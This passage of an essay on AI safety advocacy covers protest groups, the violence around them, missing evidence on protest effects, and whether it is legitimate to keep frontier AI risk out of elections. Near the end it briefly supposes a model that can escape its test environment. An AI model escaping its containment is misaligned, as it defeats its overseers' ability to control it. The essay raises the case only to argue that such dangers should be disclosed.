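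AI safety is a small field in which the same donors may fund a think tank and a protest group. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes the civic response to AI as small, concentrated in rich countries, and divided between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. Few people outside the field could name one of its organisations, let alone say whether it is moderate or radical.

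PauseAI has tried to make the distinction clear by forbidding its members from doing anything illegal. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, says it vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages. Two members who wanted to break the law left and founded Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. If the experiments carry over to AI, a group with a radical aim and lawful tactics should neither harm nor help moderates much.

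The hunger strikes of 2025 are harder to classify. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, and told Transformer that pressure comes from "actually being annoying". A hunger strike is lawful and harms only the striker. None of the experiments above tested one. Neither company stopped developing stronger models.

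### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Stop AI's other co-founder was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI condemned violence and says it removed both founders that year.

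On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026)). His lawyer calls it a vandalism case and says he is mentally ill (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*).

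His links to the protest groups were weak. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server in about two years, and the group says none explicitly called for violence. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told it would, and stopped posting. Reporters still spent the following week asking both groups about him. Elmore, who had been travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, had to answer questions about the firebombing.

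Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. This charge is more awkward for moderates than guilt by association. They can cut ties with a protest group, but many also believe that AI could kill everyone, and they cannot stop saying so without giving up their main argument.

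Advocates can at least be careful about how they word their message. John Sherman had been the Center for AI Safety's director of public engagement for little more than two weeks when clips surfaced of him saying that people should burn down the AI labs. The center parted ways with him. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

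Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Transformer adds that the climate movement grew from a few worried scientists to millions of people without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. Two incidents are too few to show whether organised protest restrains violent people or encourages them. Some of the loudest approval of the attack came from social media users with no apparent link to AI safety, so stopping safety groups from protesting would not remove the anger.

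### The missing measurements

No published study seems to have measured how AI protests affect public opinion or legislators. In a funding appeal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's director wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial the group has since run with 3,467 British adults. The trial tested messages rather than protests, comparing people's willingness to act over different harms from AI.

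The closest evidence on legislators comes from environmental protest. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* cites 2009 research by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule that linked more protest to more attention from legislators. The Fund has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and attention from legislators does not necessarily lead to a law.

Repeating the Just Stop Oil survey for AI would be difficult. Before the motorway protests began, 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Most of the country probably doesn't notice a march of 1,000 people in London, and people who have never heard of a radical group cannot compare moderates with it. For now, any effect is more likely among officials and journalists, who follow these groups. Leicht worries a good deal about officials, but the experiments surveyed only ordinary people.

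Eight weeks after the attack on Altman's home, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill, and in July several Republicans signed on to frontier safety legislation. This is rough evidence that the attack did not make AI safety too politically risky for either party to support, though it may have reduced goodwill toward the cause.

### Joining a movement or standing apart

Irreplaceable's rallies support the critics who say that a movement against AI is forming with or without safety advocates. Taking part can require very little of those advocates. At the San Francisco rally, for example, an organiser from Stop the AI Race made the case about catastrophic risk to people who had come for other reasons.

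If unions and climate campaigners built a movement, opponents also can't plausibly dismiss it as astroturfing by AI safety donors, unless those donors start paying for it. Speaking at someone else's rally is therefore much safer than founding a mass organisation with AI safety money, though the larger partners may still settle for something unrelated to frontier models.

Leicht instead proposes a set of narrow groups, each speaking for people with their own stake in AI, such as artists or workers. He bases this on Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. A group like this has a clear constituency and a limited list of demands, so other causes are less likely to take it over. If it makes a mistake, fewer people will blame AI safety as a whole.

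Encode officially sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, which suggests that a group with a narrow identity can still work on frontier AI policy. But in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for evidence of links to Elon Musk, who was suing the company. Encode denied that he funded it. Companies will probably investigate any group that threatens them, so narrow groups also need to be able to show who their members are and where their money comes from.

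## Whether it is legitimate to keep the issue quiet

Keeping public attention away from frontier AI safety could be wrong even if it led to better laws. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network made this complaint in a comment under Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He asked how Leicht dared to suggest that ordinary people had no right to understand AI risk and form an opinion on it, and wrote that "some small group in SF" had no business deciding who knows about the greatest danger to their families.

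Set out as an argument, the complaint is:

1. People exposed to a grave risk have a right to know about it and to influence the response.
2. Deliberately keeping the issue's salience low denies them this right.
3. Better laws do not make up for that denial.
4. So keeping salience low is wrong, even if it produces better laws.

Few people in this dispute would reject the first premise. A task force of the American Political Science Association argues that citizens have a right to know because they take part in governing and cannot make good collective decisions without information.

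The second premise is weaker because low salience doesn't imply ignorance. Someone can know that prominent scientists fear an AI catastrophe and still care more about the rent. Most people already tell pollsters they worry about losing control of AI, but very few rank AI as the most important issue. That ranking is also a judgment, and a campaigner who doesn't try to change it deprives them of nothing. Keeping salience low denies people their rights only if it stops them from finding out about the danger or from acting on what they know.

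We accept something like the third premise in medicine. A surgeon who operates without asking usually wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds, unless the patient is unconscious and bleeding. The premise may still seem perverse to anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone, since people have to survive to influence policy. But supporters of keeping the issue quiet would have to show that AI policy resembles the emergency. That would be awkward for Leicht, whose plan assumes there is time to consult the public later.

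### Judged on the record

Leicht admits that the democratic objection "keeps me up". He answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution while in office, and the public should then judge them on what they have done. He describes the delay as temporary, lasting at least until the lead-up to the next presidential election.

The idea dates back at least to 1774, when Burke, in *Speech to the electors of Bristol*, told the voters who had just sent him to the British Parliament that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. In the closing lines, reprinted in The Founders' Constitution, he said a member should resist a "hasty opinion" among local voters if it was plainly bad for everyone else. Political theorists call this kind of representative a trustee, as opposed to a delegate, who does what constituents ask.

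A trustee needs better judgment than the voters, at least on the issue being decided. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), points out that showing the public to be ignorant does not prove this, because its leaders may be just as ignorant. Culpepper gave Gultasli an example from Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook made money without charging its users, and Zuckerberg had to explain that it sold ads.

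The members of Congress who wrote the 2026 frontier AI bills clearly understood their subject, and they are better placed than most voters to define a safety incident. But they have no special qualification to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for faster drug research, because that is not a technical question.

Research on private negotiation supports Leicht more strongly. James Madison later said that the delegates who wrote the American constitution in 1787 could not have agreed in public, because each would have felt bound to defend whatever he had said first. The task force cites several modern studies that support Madison's view. In the Swiss parliament, members showed far more signs of listening to one another in closed sessions than in open ones. Daniel Naurin found that lobbyists' letters to regulators appealed more to self-interest when the public could read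 them, presumably because the lobbyists were also writing for their own members. After Congress opened its committee meetings in the 1970s, senators complained that compromise had become much harder. One of them, James Pearson, explained that "nobody wants to admit in public that he was wrong".

This is a good argument for letting Obernolte and Trahan negotiate in private, but not for keeping voters from thinking about AI. Madison and his colleagues drafted the Constitution in private, but they then published it, and state conventions debated it before it took effect. The political theorist Jon Elster recommends writing constitutions this way, with secrecy in committee so that people can talk seriously and open debate afterwards so that any deal has to withstand scrutiny.

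The task force distinguishes access to the negotiations from access to the reasons for the result. It thinks citizens often need only the reasons, provided they are the real ones. But if legislators drop an audit requirement and say it would have burdened start-ups, voters cannot tell whether that was the reason or whether a large developer had threatened to leave the state. The task force considers the undue influence of powerful groups the most serious source of bias in closed talks, and some of the groups involved in frontier AI are very powerful.

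### When the judgment comes

The timing of the delay is also a problem. Leicht proposed it in the spring of 2026, so it would have covered that November's midterms, when all 435 House seats were up for election. Had it worked, voters would have chosen their representatives without hearing much about the candidates' views on frontier AI, and sitting members would have finished their terms before anyone judged their record on it.

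Voters also have to notice a record before they can judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's distinction between two meanings of accountability. Representatives can explain what they did and why, or voters can sanction them by removing them from office. A senator can explain a frontier safety vote even if nobody reads the explanation, but voters won't remove a senator over an issue they don't care about, so somebody eventually has to make it salient. Leicht expects that to happen without help, and the 2026 campaign suggests he is right about AI in general. He has less reason to expect it for frontier safety, since he also thinks catastrophic risks have no easy path to public awareness.

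A delay is harmless only if voters can still change the outcome when it ends. They can ask Congress to amend a weak audit law in 2029, but they cannot undo a catastrophe that happened in 2027. A later say is of little use to someone who thinks disaster could begin within three years, as the official at Soares's dinner did. Someone who expects decades of slow progress loses very little by waiting.

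### Silence, paid silence and concealment

How far the defence from representation stretches depends on what people do to keep the issue quiet.

A think tank that drafts audit rules and never organises a rally has not stopped anyone else from speaking, and nobody has a duty to campaign on every danger they know of. In a reply to Sherman that covers this case, Leicht said he had never argued that people who want to engage with AI risk should not do so, and that democratic engagement was clearly important. He objects to "building and incubating" that engagement as a strategy. He added that if the public is as alarmed as Sherman believes, nobody needs to build a movement. The democratic objection therefore fails in this case, even without the defence from representation.

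It is harder to defend Leicht's proposal that AI companies and their critics coordinate their spending to keep candidates talking about other subjects, partly because nobody elected the people who would be paying. Burke refused to sacrifice his judgment "to any man, or to any set of men living", which covers donors as well as voters. A candidate who privately thinks AI matters but drops the subject to please a super PAC is no longer acting as a trustee.

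Burke's own career shows how a rich backer can undermine this kind of accountability. According to an editor's note in *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he had acted against his constituents' wishes so often that he clearly could not win Bristol in 1780. Their disapproval did him little harm, because he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which he kept until he retired in 1794.

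Paying to keep politicians quiet about AI is harder to challenge than paying to get them talking about it, which campaigners also do. Opponents can answer a speech and voters can ask who funded an advertisement, but they have nothing to respond to when politicians stay silent. Normally a rival who is losing in private breaks the silence, because they have a reason to tell the public. That check is lost if companies and their critics agree to stay quiet together.

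Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. Suppose the two sides announced, "We are funding candidates who avoid AI, so that voters do not interfere until we have a deal." The announcement would be a news story about AI, and would draw the public attention that the plan was meant to avoid.

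Failing the test in this way does not prove that the plan is unjust. As the encyclopedia's entry on publicity notes, police would also defeat their purpose by announcing the date of a raid on the mafia, but the raid would still be just. Luban suggests asking whether the people who would frustrate the plan have good moral grounds for doing so. Unlike the mafia, voters have such grounds when they object that two interested groups have bought their candidates' silence, so the test counts against the spending plan.

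A vaguer principle, such as "negotiators should have time to work before the campaigning starts", would easily pass Kant's test. Kant never said how general the principle should be, which is a weakness in the test. Still, it seems fair to describe the plan in enough detail that voters would recognise what was being done to them.

To his credit, Leicht published the idea under his own name. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly secret too. Leicht does not go that far. Still, publishing an idea in a newsletter for policy specialists is not the same as telling the voters it affects. Much of the objection would disappear if the groups involved disclosed their agreement, its members and its end date, though the agreement might not survive disclosure.

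A developer might find that its new model can escape its test environment, tell a few officials, and agree with them not to mention it publicly. Leicht does not defend such secrecy, and the measures he would start with include transparency and safety reporting. His argument could not justify it anyway, because voters cannot judge how officials handled a danger they never heard of. Sometimes even the officials do not know about a danger, so they cannot exercise their judgment on it. The Australian government, for example, did not know about the Medicare breach for months after it happened.

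Burke claimed a right to vote against his constituents' wishes, but not to keep them ignorant. He said a representative should live in "the most unreserved communication with his constituents" (reprinted in Bristol Ideas, 2022). By that standard, a member of Congress who believes superintelligence could kill everyone but says so only in private is failing the voters, even if the member always votes wisely.

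Some secrecy about dangers is still justified. IVN's *Is Open Government a Barrier to Legislative Action?* names national security and financial markets as areas where closed talks are easier to defend. A government that learns how a model could help someone make a pathogen should not publish the instructions. But it can tell citizens enough to let them demand a response: that the model has a dangerous ability, that the details are being withheld because they would help an attacker, and who is checking that decision.

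### Anger as a correction

Under the defence from representation, voters should give their representatives more time. That is a lot to expect if those representatives have already ignored them, as Culpepper thinks they have on AI regulation. He describes populism as democracy's way of telling elites to "listen harder", a phrase he borrows from the political theorists Stephen Macedo and Jane Mansbridge.

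Anger can also damage a democracy, so Culpepper and Lee (2026), in *When Populism Can Be Good*, try to separate two kinds of it, using 36,000 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. One set of attitudes concerns political failure, and includes the beliefs that elections do not matter, that the mainstream media lie and that a small group runs the world. The other concerns economic unfairness, and includes the beliefs that elites owe their success to a rigged economy and do not understand ordinary people's problems. Culpepper and Lee report that people with the first set of attitudes tend to have negative views of minorities, while people with the second tend to have positive views of minorities and to be hostile to billionaires and large corporations. They call the second kind "good populism".

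If they are right, a campaign that turns public anger on AI companies may help democracy work rather than undermine it. But the surveys show which attitudes go together, not which laws follow from them. A government could satisfy a general demand for AI regulation with a weak disclosure law. Anger at companies also doesn't always lead people to support government action. When Culpepper and his colleagues had people read an article describing their country's economy as rigged, support for redistribution rose everywhere except the United States. Americans seemed to accept that the system was rigged, but did not trust the government to fix it.

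Given this distinction, keeping the issue quiet also carries a danger that Leicht does not discuss. Much of the anger about AI is economic, directed at electricity bills and rich executives. If voters discovered that the companies and their critics had agreed to keep AI out of an election, they would have real evidence that a small group was running things. That would probably push some of them towards the more harmful kind of populism.

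### Honesty in choosing a message

Supporters of the public route can also treat voters as something to manage. Trippenbach and colleagues want rules that reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because those subjects are more likely to make people act. They expect the resulting pressure to create "policy demand" for broader rules. They also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings about extinction. This view of the public is hardly more respectful than Leicht's doubt that a roused public can produce a precise safety law.

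Choosing a true message because it works is not dishonest. Jobs and children matter in their own right, and campaigners need not list all their motives. The problem arises when the stated aim differs from the real one. The encyclopedia gives the example of courts whose true purpose is to keep the peace, but which do so best if people believe their purpose is justice. A safety group would be in a similar position if it recruited parents to protect children from chatbots, then gave up the child-protection clause in a bill to get audits of frontier models.

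One commenter under *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* thinks extinction risk is massively overblown and would not join a movement solely about it, but would join one about harms that are already visible. Suppose this person signs a petition for safety testing of chatbots. If the organisers want that testing too, they do not wrong the signer by also hoping it sets a precedent, but they would by telling a senator that the signer supports licensing frontier models.

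A group can check itself by asking whether its supporters would still sign after reading its strategy document. It could also publish the document to find out. Trippenbach and colleagues published theirs, but a parent who sees an advertisement about chatbots is unlikely to have read the paper behind it.

The post defends starting with familiar harms on the grounds that the aim is to lead people to "a fuller, more informed picture". That defence is fair if the campaign does tell people about the larger risk while they can still leave. The post also argues that everyone should take part in decisions that bind everyone. If so, the participants should know what they are helping to decide.

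In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares sets a higher standard by asking speakers to name the central problem plainly and say how bad they think it is. His ideal advocate tells a senator what they believe, offers to explain why, and suggests working together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

An advocate could tell parents that a bill would protect their children, and add that the companies it covers may be building something that could kill everyone. A campaigner who hides the larger aim of preventing that brings people in under false pretences. This seems worse than negotiating quietly and saying so, which leaves the public out but does not mislead it. The campaign would lose some supporters by being open about its larger aim, but whether to stay is their decision.
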